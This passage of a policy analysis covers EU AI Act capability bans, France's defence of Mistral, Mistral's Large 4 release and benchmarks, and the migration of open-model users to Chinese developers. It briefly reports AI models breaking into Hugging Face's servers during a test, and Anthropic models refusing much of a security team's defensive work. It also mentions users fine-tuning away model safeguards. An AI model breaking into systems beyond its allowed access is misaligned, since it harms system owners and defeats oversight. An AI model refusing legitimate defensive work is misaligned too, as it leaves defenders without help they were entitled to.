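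An amendment adopted in July 2026 closed this gap and made Article 5 depend slightly more on what a system can do. The two new bans, which took effect on 2 December, cover systems made to produce such images. They also cover systems whose "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the images a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not installed adequate safeguards (European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). A company may therefore build a system that is able to produce the images, and may sell it if the safeguards are adequate. The preamble adds that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability.

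The wording is lenient towards open release. The second test applies only if a system can produce the images "without requiring significant technical modification". If users get around the safeguards, the provider need only take corrective measures that are reasonable for that system, and the preamble makes allowance for open-source releases in judging what is reasonable. Suppose a company publishes an image model that refuses to undress people, and a stranger fine-tunes it to remove that safeguard. The company would arguably not be in breach, but the stranger would be if they used the altered model to make the images. This is more lenient than the worst-case standard that Tse and colleagues propose for open models.

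### National champion or matter of principle

The timing suggests that France was defending Mistral. France was ready to place duties on general-purpose AI in 2022, when no prominent French company was making it, but opposed binding duties in 2023, when Mistral was. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, called the change of position by France, Germany and Italy a "U-turn" made under pressure from domestic companies. In the talks, France and Germany argued openly that firms such as Mistral would suffer. Germany also favoured a company of its own, Aleph Alpha, whose founder and staff met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. In its lobbying papers, Aleph Alpha asked for rules on applications only.

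There is also evidence that the objection to regulating the technology itself was sincere. Italy signed the joint paper although it had no comparable company to protect. The Act had regulated uses from the start, so its critics could fairly say that Parliament had changed the approach. O has kept making the argument since leaving Mistral. In 2026 he regretted that the EU had postponed duties on high-risk uses, including those affecting children, although those duties would burden his new education company.

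France's opposition to tiers is harder to interpret. If France had wanted only to protect Mistral's existing business, a strict upper tier that covered OpenAI but not Mistral would have suited it. France may have opposed the tier on principle, or because it expected Mistral to reach that level soon. Google (2023) also warned against dividing models into many tiers, so small European firms were not the only ones making this argument.

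The deepfake ban is the best test of the principle that only uses should be regulated, because France helped to write the ban. In February 2026 France and Spain each proposed adding it to Article 5, according to Agence Europe's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act to explicitly ban AI*. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries' position* that the following month the two countries, along with Germany and Slovakia, threatened to block the whole package of amendments unless it included the ban. A government firmly opposed to regulating anything but uses would not have done this. National interest therefore probably explains most of France's position in 2023, while the principle gave it a respectable argument that many officials may well have believed.

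Mistral's partnership with Microsoft, announced in February 2024, made some legislators more suspicious. Microsoft invested €15 million and would distribute Mistral's models through its cloud. Mistral had argued for a sovereign European industry, and Green members of the European Parliament now asked the Commission to examine whether it had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that people involved in the talks had noticed the American companies' lobbying fade towards the end, when Mistral was making the case for them. This is equally consistent with a secret arrangement and with the American companies leaving the lobbying to a more popular ally that wanted the same thing. Either way, the deal weakened the claim that lighter rules would keep Europe independent of American technology.

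### What France would probably accept

Mensch soon described the final Act as "perfectly manageable", and by March 2025 he thought it ["in a workable state"]. The warning that it might kill Mistral was evidently too strong, at least for the version that passed. Negotiators should expect similar warnings about any capability prohibition and not take them as a final position. But the 2023 duties only required companies to describe and test their models. A ban could stop Mistral from publishing a model at all, so France would have a much stronger reason to fight it.

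France's resistance would probably depend on which ability the rule restricted. No French company relies on sexual deepfakes for its income, and none would lose customers if its models could not help design a pathogen. France supported a ban on sexual deepfakes and might support one on help with pathogen design, although the deepfake ban followed a public scandal with identifiable victims. A limit on hacking ability would affect Mistral's coding models, and a limit based on training compute would revive the 2023 argument almost unchanged.

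When France accepted the AI Act, EU voting rules prevented it from blocking the law without more allies, and holding out might have reduced its influence over the details. A treaty, by contrast, binds only the states that join it. An EU law is therefore more likely than a treaty to bind France to a capability prohibition it dislikes, but the law would apply to American and Chinese developers only when they offered their models in Europe.

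## France, Mistral and European rules on powerful models since 2024

Mistral is much bigger than it was in 2023, when France fought for it in Brussels. By September 2026 investors valued it at more than €21 billion, and the French armed forces had a contract to use its models. France now has more to lose from a rule that stops Mistral publishing a model. How much more depends on how close Mistral is to the limit the rule sets, and on most measures it is still far behind the leading American companies.

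### What the French state contributes

The French state owns part of Mistral through Bpifrance, its public investment bank, which joined the company's first funding round in June 2023 and its latest, worth €3 billion. Mistral's announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, also lists as investors the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission launched with private backers. The announcement gives no sums for individual investors, but the French public share is probably small. Samsung led the latest round, and the Dutch company ASML supplied €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion raised in the previous one, in September 2025. Boero (2026) asks in *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?* how French the company still is, given its American, Asian and Gulf investors.

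The French state is also a Mistral customer. In December 2025 the armed forces ministry awarded the company a framework agreement that lets the forces and several public research bodies use its models on French-controlled infrastructure. The ministry did not disclose a price. In November 2025 the French and German governments had announced plans with Mistral and SAP, a German software company, for AI tools in public administration. The AI Act does not cover the military work because it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A treaty that banned certain systems for everyone, including armies, would go further than any AI law France has accepted.

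The largest planned sums are for computing. In May 2025 Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced a campus near Paris that is meant to reach 1.4 gigawatts. In March 2026 Bpifrance was one of seven banks that lent Mistral $830 million for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. Mistral's current computing resources are much smaller. Its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, said the company trained its newest model on a 10-megawatt cluster in France, "a fraction of what all the competitors use" (Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

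Just before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, President Macron told television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, instead of ChatGPT. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) describes the company as Macron's chosen standard-bearer for French innovation.

Much as in China, the French state buys from Mistral, invests in it and promotes it, while the company decides what to publish. But France has only one laboratory releasing strong open models, compared with half a dozen in China, so a limit that applied to Mistral's best model would affect France's entire policy on open models.

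### Which models Mistral publishes

Mistral has not always released its best models under open licences. As of September 2025, most of its open models were its smaller ones, according to Contrary Research. It reserved its "premier" models for paying customers or licensed them only for research and other non-commercial use. In December 2025, it released Large 3, then its most capable model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

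| Model | Date | Weights | Licence or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium 3 | May 2025 | Closed | Commercial |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| Ministral 3, in three sizes | December 2025 | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| Small 4 | March 2026 | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Open | Modified MIT |
| Large 4 preview | 6 October 2026 | Closed | Hosted service |
| Large 4, reduced moderation | October 2026 | Closed | Vetted partners and state authorities |
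| Large 4 | 29 October 2026 | Open | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight |

Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, and anyone may download, modify and use it commercially. But a company that wants to offer it to others as a hosted service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral, as Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, explains. (The title refers to Mistral's nickname for the model.)

That condition probably disqualifies Mistral's model, the best-known open model in Europe, from the AI Act's exemption for open models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it requires users to buy a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The practical effect is modest because the exemption mainly spares developers paperwork.

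Mistral released Large 4 in stages, much as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. For three weeks before publication, cybersecurity companies, other vetted partners and "state authorities" looked for weaknesses by attacking a version of the model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities (Mistral). The company did not name the authorities, but at least one government evidently had a chance to object before the weights came out.

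### How far Mistral trails the frontier

Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Large 4 scored 26 on it in early December 2026 (Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*). Google's Gemini 4 Neon had scored 61 in November and ranked third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

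The gap is smaller on the tasks Mistral has concentrated on. The table compares Large 4 with the strongest Chinese open-weight model and a leading American model. The versions of the general index differ slightly, so differences of one or two points are not meaningful.

| Test | Large 4 | Chinese open model | American closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 26 | 32 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3) | 61 (Gemini 4 Neon) |
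| Coding Agent Index | 48 | About the same (GLM-5.3) | 59 (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, coding by agents | 41% | 40% (GLM-5.3) | 60.9% (Mythos 5.1) |
| Cyber Index | 51% | 57% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | Distorted by refusals |

The general scores for the Chinese models are from October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) also gave a score of 46 to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet public. An October preview of Mistral's Large 4 was already the best model from outside the United States and China, but it ranked behind open models from four Chinese companies (Downing 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*).

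A limit on dangerous capabilities could affect Mistral because of its models' cybersecurity skills. The company said in October that Large 4 ranked among the world's top five models on the Cyber Index, which tests how well a model finds and fixes flaws in real software. Stock called it the best open model for cyber work, although Mistral's own chart shows DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro ahead of it.

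Even the more modest ranking overstates the model's ability. In one of the index's tests, a model must reproduce a vulnerability and then patch it. The preview scored 82 per cent, the highest result of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refuse the task. Maier points out that the result partly reflects refusal policy rather than skill. The index also provides little evidence of whether Large 4 could carry out the kind of 32-step network attack on which British and American evaluators tested Kimi K3. Still, finding and reproducing flaws is part of an attacker's work, so a capability limit on hacking would have to be set quite high for Large 4 to fall clearly below it.

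A limit based on training compute would leave more room. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations for each token of training text, multiplied by the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each request). Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so it would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations at about 34 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a large model now. An estimate based on the hardware is similar. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia chips, which at typical efficiency would perform 10^25 operations in about a month. They would take most of a year to reach 10^26, the threshold in China's draft export rules. Large 4 is therefore probably close to the EU threshold, perhaps over it, and well below the Chinese one.

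### What Mistral has promised

Like Z.ai, Mistral signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, but Mistral missed the deadline. In March 2025 METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, and Mistral was not among them.

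In July 2025 Mistral asked for a delay to the AI Act while preparing in case it did not get one. On 3 July its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and the heads of more than 40 other European companies asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years, both for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. About a week later the Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the Act, and Mistral was one of the first companies to say that it would sign. Signing also added little work, since a company that does not sign has to prove its compliance in some other way.

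The code comes closer to a capability limit than anything else Mistral has accepted. A developer of a systemic-risk model must assess four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- offensive hacking;
- harmful manipulation of people.

For each danger, the developer defines levels of risk and decides in advance which are acceptable. If a model's risk is not acceptable, the developer must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk, and the code mentions withholding, withdrawing or recalling the model. The developer sets its own limits, as under the Seoul commitments, but the Commission's AI Office receives the framework and a report on each model, and can challenge both. The public may see very little, because the code asks for published summaries only where they are needed to deal with the risks.

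Mistral published one prominent safety result with Large 4. The model refused an average of 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests across three sets of test prompts, compared with 94 per cent for Kimi K3, 87 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 51 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This score is respectable for a hosted chatbot, but it is the wrong measure for a model that anyone can download because, as Maier notes, none of these figures measures how easily someone can fine-tune the refusals away. Mistral had a version with reduced moderation, so it could have reported the worst-case results that Tse and colleagues recommend.

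Maier also reports that Mistral saw some cyber misuse in its live traffic and was adjusting its guardrails in response. Mistral can make such adjustments only on its own service.

### France and the EU on red lines

In May 2024, France, 26 other countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to work on thresholds beyond which a frontier model's risks would be severe without mitigation. They planned to develop proposals before the next summit, which France was to host. This gave the French government a rare chance to lead on capability limits, but it did not do so.

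The statement that France put forward at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025 contains no thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and France dropped the attempt to agree on them. The statement calls for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe, and gives priority to wider access, jobs, energy use and avoiding concentrated markets. About 60 countries supported it, including China and India. The United States and Britain refused, and the British government complained that the text did not adequately address national security or offer enough practical clarity on global governance. Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI and to promise simpler European rules. Less than two weeks before the summit, France had set up a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, to measure dangerous capabilities.

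The EU then loosened some of its own rules. The Commission at first rejected any pause. At a summit in Berlin in November 2025, France and Germany asked for a 12-month delay to the duties on high-risk AI systems, and the next day the Commission proposed postponing them. Amendments adopted in July 2026 moved these duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendments did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, so the delay helped Mistral's customers more than its researchers.

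By autumn 2026 the Commission had gone slightly further than France by signing the September appeal for mandatory testing, which France did not initially join. France's alternative, the Paris Call in November, sets no shared limits. Neither France nor the EU has endorsed a list of red lines for what AI models can do.

### Whether the Commission can reach Chinese weights

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts, before ordering the developer to change or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the European market before 2 August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

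In principle, these powers cover Qwen and DeepSeek. The Act covers models supplied free of charge, and the Commission's guidelines treat uploading a model to a public repository for direct download as one way of placing it on the EU market. When Alibaba publishes Qwen weights on Hugging Face, where Europeans can download them, it is the provider and has the same duties as Mistral.

How many of those duties apply depends partly on how much computation was used to train the model. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the systemic-risk threshold. An efficient Chinese laboratory can thus publish a very strong model that the law does not presume to pose systemic risk, although the Commission may still classify it as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

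If the Commission decided that a new Qwen model posed a serious risk, it could test the weights without Alibaba's help, since its experts can download them. It could also order Alibaba to withdraw the model. Alibaba has a cloud business in Europe that a fine would hurt, but DeepSeek has much less to lose there. Hugging Face, which has a large office in Paris, would probably take the files down, but the Chinese repository ModelScope could keep offering them. The order would not bind people who already had copies, because the duties fall on the company that supplied the model.

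European companies that build on the model are mostly outside the model rules too. Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that. But if Alibaba clearly excluded the EU from its distribution, a firm that put the model into a product for the European market would count as the provider. So the Commission could make a withdrawn model unattractive to banks and carmakers, but it couldn't do much to stop a hacker from using it.

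In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the DeepSeek app disappeared from the Italian app stores. Italians could still download the weights and run the same model at home. The authority was enforcing privacy law and had no reason to pursue the weights, but if the Commission tried to restrict a model, blocking the service would likewise leave the weights available.

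Although European law does not favour Chinese developers in principle, in practice it is harder on Mistral than on them, because Mistral cannot leave Europe, publishes its weights as a European company and would pay any fine. French officials can fairly complain that any limit the EU adopts alone would have the same effect.

### Europe's publicly funded open models

Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. It is much more fully open than Large 4, because its developers published the training data and methods along with the weights, under Apache 2.0. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × 10^24 operations. That is below the European threshold and about a sixteenth of the Chinese one.

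OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 universities, companies and computing centres, is smaller still for now. It began in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, just over half of it from the EU, to build open models for all the EU's official languages. Mistral's last funding round raised 80 times that amount. The consortium's early releases were research models of about two billion parameters.

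Neither project comes near any limit that governments have proposed for general capability. They do not help a government that wants a European rival to OpenAI, but they would modestly help one that wanted to accept a limit. Much of what European administrations want from open AI, such as data that stays in-house and good support for smaller languages, does not require a model close to the frontier.

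### Two predictions about France

France might accept a capability limit set far above Mistral's level, because it would lose nothing it already has. It might instead refuse, because such a limit would make the American laboratories' lead permanent. The evidence is indirect, since nobody has proposed a capability limit to France.

The scores support the first prediction, at least for general ability. If a ban began somewhere above Gemini 4 Neon, Large 4 would have to gain more than 35 points on the index before the ban affected Mistral. The company has already accepted, through the code, that some models should not go on the market.

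But France bases its policy on where Mistral might be in a few years. In 2023 it opposed a stricter tier of rules that would not yet have applied to Mistral. The company now has €3 billion to spend on catching up, and it is improving quickly. Medium 3.5, from April, scores 5 on the index on which Large 4 scores 26. Three more weeks of training raised Large 4 from 28 to 41 per cent on Terminal-Bench. Mistral says it is committed to building the world's most capable models and releasing them openly, which a permanent ceiling on open models, however high, would rule out. France's decision not to join the September appeal at the start is a small piece of further evidence, since the appeal would have required little of Mistral, which already tests its models before release.

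The second prediction is right about some limits and wrong about others. A ban on *building* systems above a certain capability level would stop the American laboratories first. Mistral could continue until it reached the same level, so the American lead would shrink. If France cares about the gap, it should welcome this kind of limit, provided that the Americans had to give up any models already above that level and somebody could verify that they had.

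A ban on *releasing the weights* of such systems would do what the French fear, because Mistral would have to compete as a hosted service with far less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic. European customers would then depend on access that Washington can suspend, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. Stock's main argument for Large 4 is that nobody can suspend access to published weights, and he says customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask about continuity first.

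Models' hacking ability makes the choice harder. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. Hugging Face's security team tried to respond with Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work, so the team switched to an open Chinese model from Z.ai, as Nolan reports. French officials could reasonably conclude that a ban on releasing capable cyber models would leave European defenders worse off in an emergency. That argument supports giving such models to defenders, but it does not require giving them to everybody. Mistral already gives one version of Large 4 only to vetted partners and state authorities.

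France would probably sign a ban on building systems well beyond today's frontier if the United States and China were bound by it and inspectors could verify it. It would probably refuse a ban that covered only the release of model weights, at almost any capability threshold, unless European governments and companies had guaranteed access to the closed models that remained.

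## The move of open-model use from American to Chinese developers

European governments fear that a limit on open release would leave their companies dependent on foreign models. Users of open models have already moved once from American to Chinese developers, without any law requiring it. Between 2024 and 2026, Meta, the main American publisher of open models, released fewer of its best ones. Chinese companies released many more, and developers in much of the world adopted them. This shift gives a rough idea of how users might move if a rule bound only Western developers, although it differs from a ban in important ways.

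### Meta's retreat from open release

Most leading American laboratories already kept their best models closed. Anthropic had not released any of its Claude models openly, and OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Google kept Gemini closed but released the smaller, related Gemma models. Meta was the exception, publishing a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters in July 2024 that performed nearly as well as the best closed models of the time. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that openness was good for the company.

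Llama 4 followed in April 2025 and disappointed many developers. Meta had announced a larger version but did not publish it. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it made open, and in 2026 Meta launched its next flagship, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights. The American retreat from publishing top models was mostly Meta's, so it provides only limited evidence about displacement.

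### Downloads and derivatives

Most figures on the use of open models come from Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading language models there and assigns each to a region by its developer's headquarters. Total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American models in late July 2025. By March 2026 the Chinese total was 1.15 billion, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Lambert campaigns for more American investment in open models, so he has a reason to stress the Chinese lead, but Hugging Face's own counts also show one.

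After ChatGPT appeared, Mistral's first models gave Europe more than half of all downloads. The United States then took the lead with Llama 3, and China took it with DeepSeek and Qwen. Although no government had stopped Mistral from publishing any model, Europe's share of new derivatives, which developers make by adapting existing models, fell from 58 per cent in January 2024 to 4 per cent in February 2026. China's share reached 70 per cent.

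A "download" in these figures is any request for a model's files, so an automated testing system that fetches the same small model every hour adds far more to the count than a bank that downloads a model once and serves a million customers from its own copy. The count also leaves out downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. This way of counting favours small models, and about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In February 2026 six small Qwen models had as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

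Derivative counts are harder to inflate automatically, because someone has to change a model and upload the result. Lambert and Brand count only derivatives that have more than five downloads and whose makers name the parent model. Even so, they attribute a jump in Qwen's count in June 2024 mostly to spam. The measure also counts an abandoned hobby project the same as a widely used product.

Hugging Face published newer totals in August 2026, reported by TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* and by Constellation Research:

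| Developer | Downloads in 2026, to August | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2,045 million | 151,448 |
| Google | 418 million | 82,506 |
| Meta | 227 million | About 58,000 |

Qwen had almost five times as many downloads as Google's models but less than twice as many derivatives, so the size of the Chinese lead depends heavily on the measure. Alibaba claims higher figures for Qwen, with more than 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivatives. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, gives the 3 billion as a six-month figure. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) describes it as a running total across all platforms, which is more plausible and would explain much of the gap.

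Scientific papers offer a check that bots cannot distort. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examines which models researchers chose for studies of language models. Among papers that used a single family of models, Chinese models made up 60.5 per cent of the open-weight choices, and Qwen alone made up nearly half. That figure probably overstates Qwen's use in the wider economy, because researchers pick open models for reasons that many businesses do not share, such as repeating an experiment on exactly the same weights.

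### Traffic through OpenRouter

OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of open and closed models through a single programming interface, and its records show which models people run. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025), by a team from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. The team could see details such as the model used and the number of tokens going in and out, but not what users wrote. They classed a model as open if its weights were public, and as Chinese if its developer was in mainland China, Hong Kong or Taiwan.

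Chinese open models' share of weekly tokens rose from a low of 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to a high of nearly 30 per cent in some weeks within a year. The share fluctuated, averaging about 13 per cent over the year. Open models from the rest of the world averaged 13.7 per cent, and closed models from outside China about 70 per cent.

Lambert and Brand put the Chinese share on the same platform much higher, at 72.7 per cent in January 2026. Their figure covers only the ten most-used open models, whereas the figure from Aubakirova and colleagues covers all models. Both figures can be right, because Chinese developers could dominate open models while most users still preferred closed ones.

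That preference weakened during 2026. In the week ending 22 November, OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens, and six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Those six handled 111 trillion tokens, or 53 per cent of the total, while the other three, all American, handled 19 trillion. The ranking does not separate open models from closed ones or identify who made the models that handled the remaining 38 per cent.

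The platform's traffic had also grown about 29-fold in a year, from 7.18 trillion tokens a week. The three leading American models now handle more than twice as many tokens as the whole platform did then. Some customers switched to Chinese models, but much of the change in shares probably comes from new customers and new uses that started with cheap Chinese models.

American companies' use of Chinese models through OpenRouter also rose. It averaged 4.5 per cent of their tokens in the first half of 2025 and stayed above 30 per cent in every week from 8 February 2026, according to a CNBC report that Human Progress quotes. By July it was about 60 per cent (eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026)). The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that Lindy, a start-up, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude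 to DeepSeek and says it saves millions. Claude is a closed model, so the shortage of American open models does not explain all of the Chinese growth.

OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. It does not handle requests sent directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, to models on a company's own servers, or to consumer apps. Its customers can compare prices and change models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to cost than most. The payments company Ramp found that only 6.1 per cent of its business customers that spent money on AI in July 2026 paid for platforms of this type, up from 4.5 per cent in January (Fortune (2026)).

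Token counts are also a poor measure of spending. Customers send Chinese models a lot of routine work but still pay American companies for much of the difficult work. The largest category of spending on OpenRouter is writing software to a specification, where Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 per cent of the money. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 per cent, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026).

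### Singapore's choice of base model

Governments have also switched to Chinese models, and Singapore is the best-documented case. Its national AI programme, AI Singapore, makes a family of open models called SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia. TechNode (2025) reported in November that the programme had replaced Meta's models with Alibaba's. The new version is based on Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens covering 119 languages and dialects. It was then trained on another 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. Alibaba gave technical support, and AI Singapore supplied regional data and tested the result.

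IMDA, Singapore's digital development authority, says that SEA-LION builds on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama as well as Qwen, so it is too strong to say that Singapore dropped American models. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* counts four different bases. AI Singapore has also kept using Qwen, and its later *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, funded by the country's National Research Foundation, starts from the newer Qwen3.6.

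Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, said in June 2026 that countries should choose AI for its capabilities rather than its origin (AsiaOne's *Choose value over origin* (2026)). On that view, if a Western rule took the best American open models off the market, Singapore could use any suitable model still available, wherever it came from. South Korea has hedged more. It named five domestic companies as national champions in 2025, and three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at once the following February (Hugging Face (2026)).

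### Whether the American retreat caused the shift

Many of the Chinese gains came before Meta's retreat, so the retreat cannot explain them. Lambert and Brand find that the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024 on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which. Meta was still publishing its top models then. Llama's share of tokens among the leading open models on OpenRouter peaked at 37.4 per cent in January 2025, and by August no Meta model was in the monthly top ten. Zuckerberg did not announce his more cautious approach until the end of July.

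Developers had largely abandoned Llama on OpenRouter while Meta was still offering it. This loss of users may have contributed to Meta's retreat from open models, since a company that is losing the open market has less to gain from publishing. The American decline on Hugging Face began earlier. American developers had more than 60 per cent of all downloads there in late 2022, including image models and other systems, and began losing share in 2023 as small teams adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion (The Decoder).

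Chinese models also improved over the same period, and they were cheap. Luong attributes their spread to openness and low prices together, and an OpenRouter employee put the saving at 60 to 90 per cent. Chinese companies also changed their strategy for their own reasons. Baidu published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 items in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent each published eight or nine times as many as before. A Western ban would change only the supply of Western models. Nobody can tell from these two years how much that alone would have moved users, because Chinese quality, prices and strategy were changing too.

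The evidence on speed is much better. Xiaomi, a Chinese company best known for phones, published its MiMo-V2-Flash model in December 2025. By January the model had 27.2 per cent of the tokens going to OpenRouter's leading open models. Aubakirova and colleagues also find that capable newcomers can win substantial traffic within weeks. Developers who want an open model do not seem very attached to any one supplier, probably because switching models often takes little more than changing a setting and doing some testing.

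A ban that removed American open models would therefore probably send many of their users to Chinese ones within months, provided that the Chinese models were nearly as good and remained legal to use. This displacement of use would not require any Chinese company to publish a model it would otherwise have kept closed. DeepSeek published V3 and R1, the two models that did most to change the market, while Meta was still a serious competitor. There is no sign in the usage figures that Chinese laboratories were waiting for American developers to withdraw before publishing. If they published partly to compete with Llama, a ban on American releases might weaken one of their motives.

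### The most-used models and the most capable ones

The median model downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 had 406 million parameters, according to the site's report. Kimi K3 is thousands of times larger. No serious capability prohibition would apply to a model of the median size, so most downloads would continue as before.

Qwen leads among models below 10 billion parameters, with 44 per cent of downloads, but DeepSeek leads among those above 250 billion, with 47 per cent. Moonshot and Z.ai had the strongest open models in the British and American hacking tests but have few users by comparison. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* suggests that even if the United States regains the smartest open models in 2026, they could still be used far less than Qwen.

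A model's popularity matters a great deal to a government worried about influence or lost business, but hardly at all to a negotiator worried about misuse, because one well-equipped group with a copy is enough to cause harm. People who say that China has "won" open models are usually thinking of influence or business. Their figures do not show how many dangerous models Chinese companies have released, or whether those companies would release more if Western companies stopped.

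The two measures diverged further in November 2026, when Alibaba, the most-downloaded developer in the world, launched its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. The Business Times' *China's top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models* (2026) links such restraint among leading Chinese companies to signals from Beijing about AI's risks. Alibaba's smaller and older models could keep it first in downloads for a long time, even if it never publishes the weights of another model near the frontier.

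### Open models as American policy

The US government responded to the rise of Chinese open models by promoting open release too. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that open models could become global standards in business and research and therefore had geostrategic value. It called for leading American open models, better access to computing for start-ups and academics, and help for small businesses in adopting open models. Like China's AI Plus opinions of the following month, it left each developer free to decide whether to release its models openly.

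In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open language models since GPT-2. It released both under the Apache 2.0 licence but kept its strongest models closed. Lambert and Brand find that, six months after release, gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of similar size had at the same age. Users were evidently willing to move back to an American developer that offered something they wanted. The success was uneven, though, and *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* finds gpt-oss in only 0.7 per cent of research papers.

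Lambert launched the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project in the same month. The campaign, which began as his "American DeepSeek Project", seeks more money for open language models and research in the United States (Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*). Nvidia, which sells the chips that most open models run on, has since become the most active of the newer American publishers. Its Nemotron models had 30.7 million downloads by March 2026, a thirtieth of Qwen's total, but by November one of them was among the nine most-used models on OpenRouter.

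Meta returned to open release on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0 that can run on a home computer with a single graphics card (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). *Meta押注“开放权重”AI* (金融界, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg also promised to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) describes the plan more vaguely, as a way for developers to get access to that model. Releasing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 would return Meta to publishing strong models as well as small ones.

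In an essay the same day, Zuckerberg warned against a few companies or governments controlling advanced AI and asked the US government to help American open models compete. He argued that foreign laboratories have an advantage because American ones face more restrictions on the data they may use for training. Those restrictions are the closest thing in this episode to a rule that binds only one side, but the claim comes from an interested party who was asking for them to be loosened. He did not think blocking foreign open models would work, and he wanted American ones to be the best in the world.

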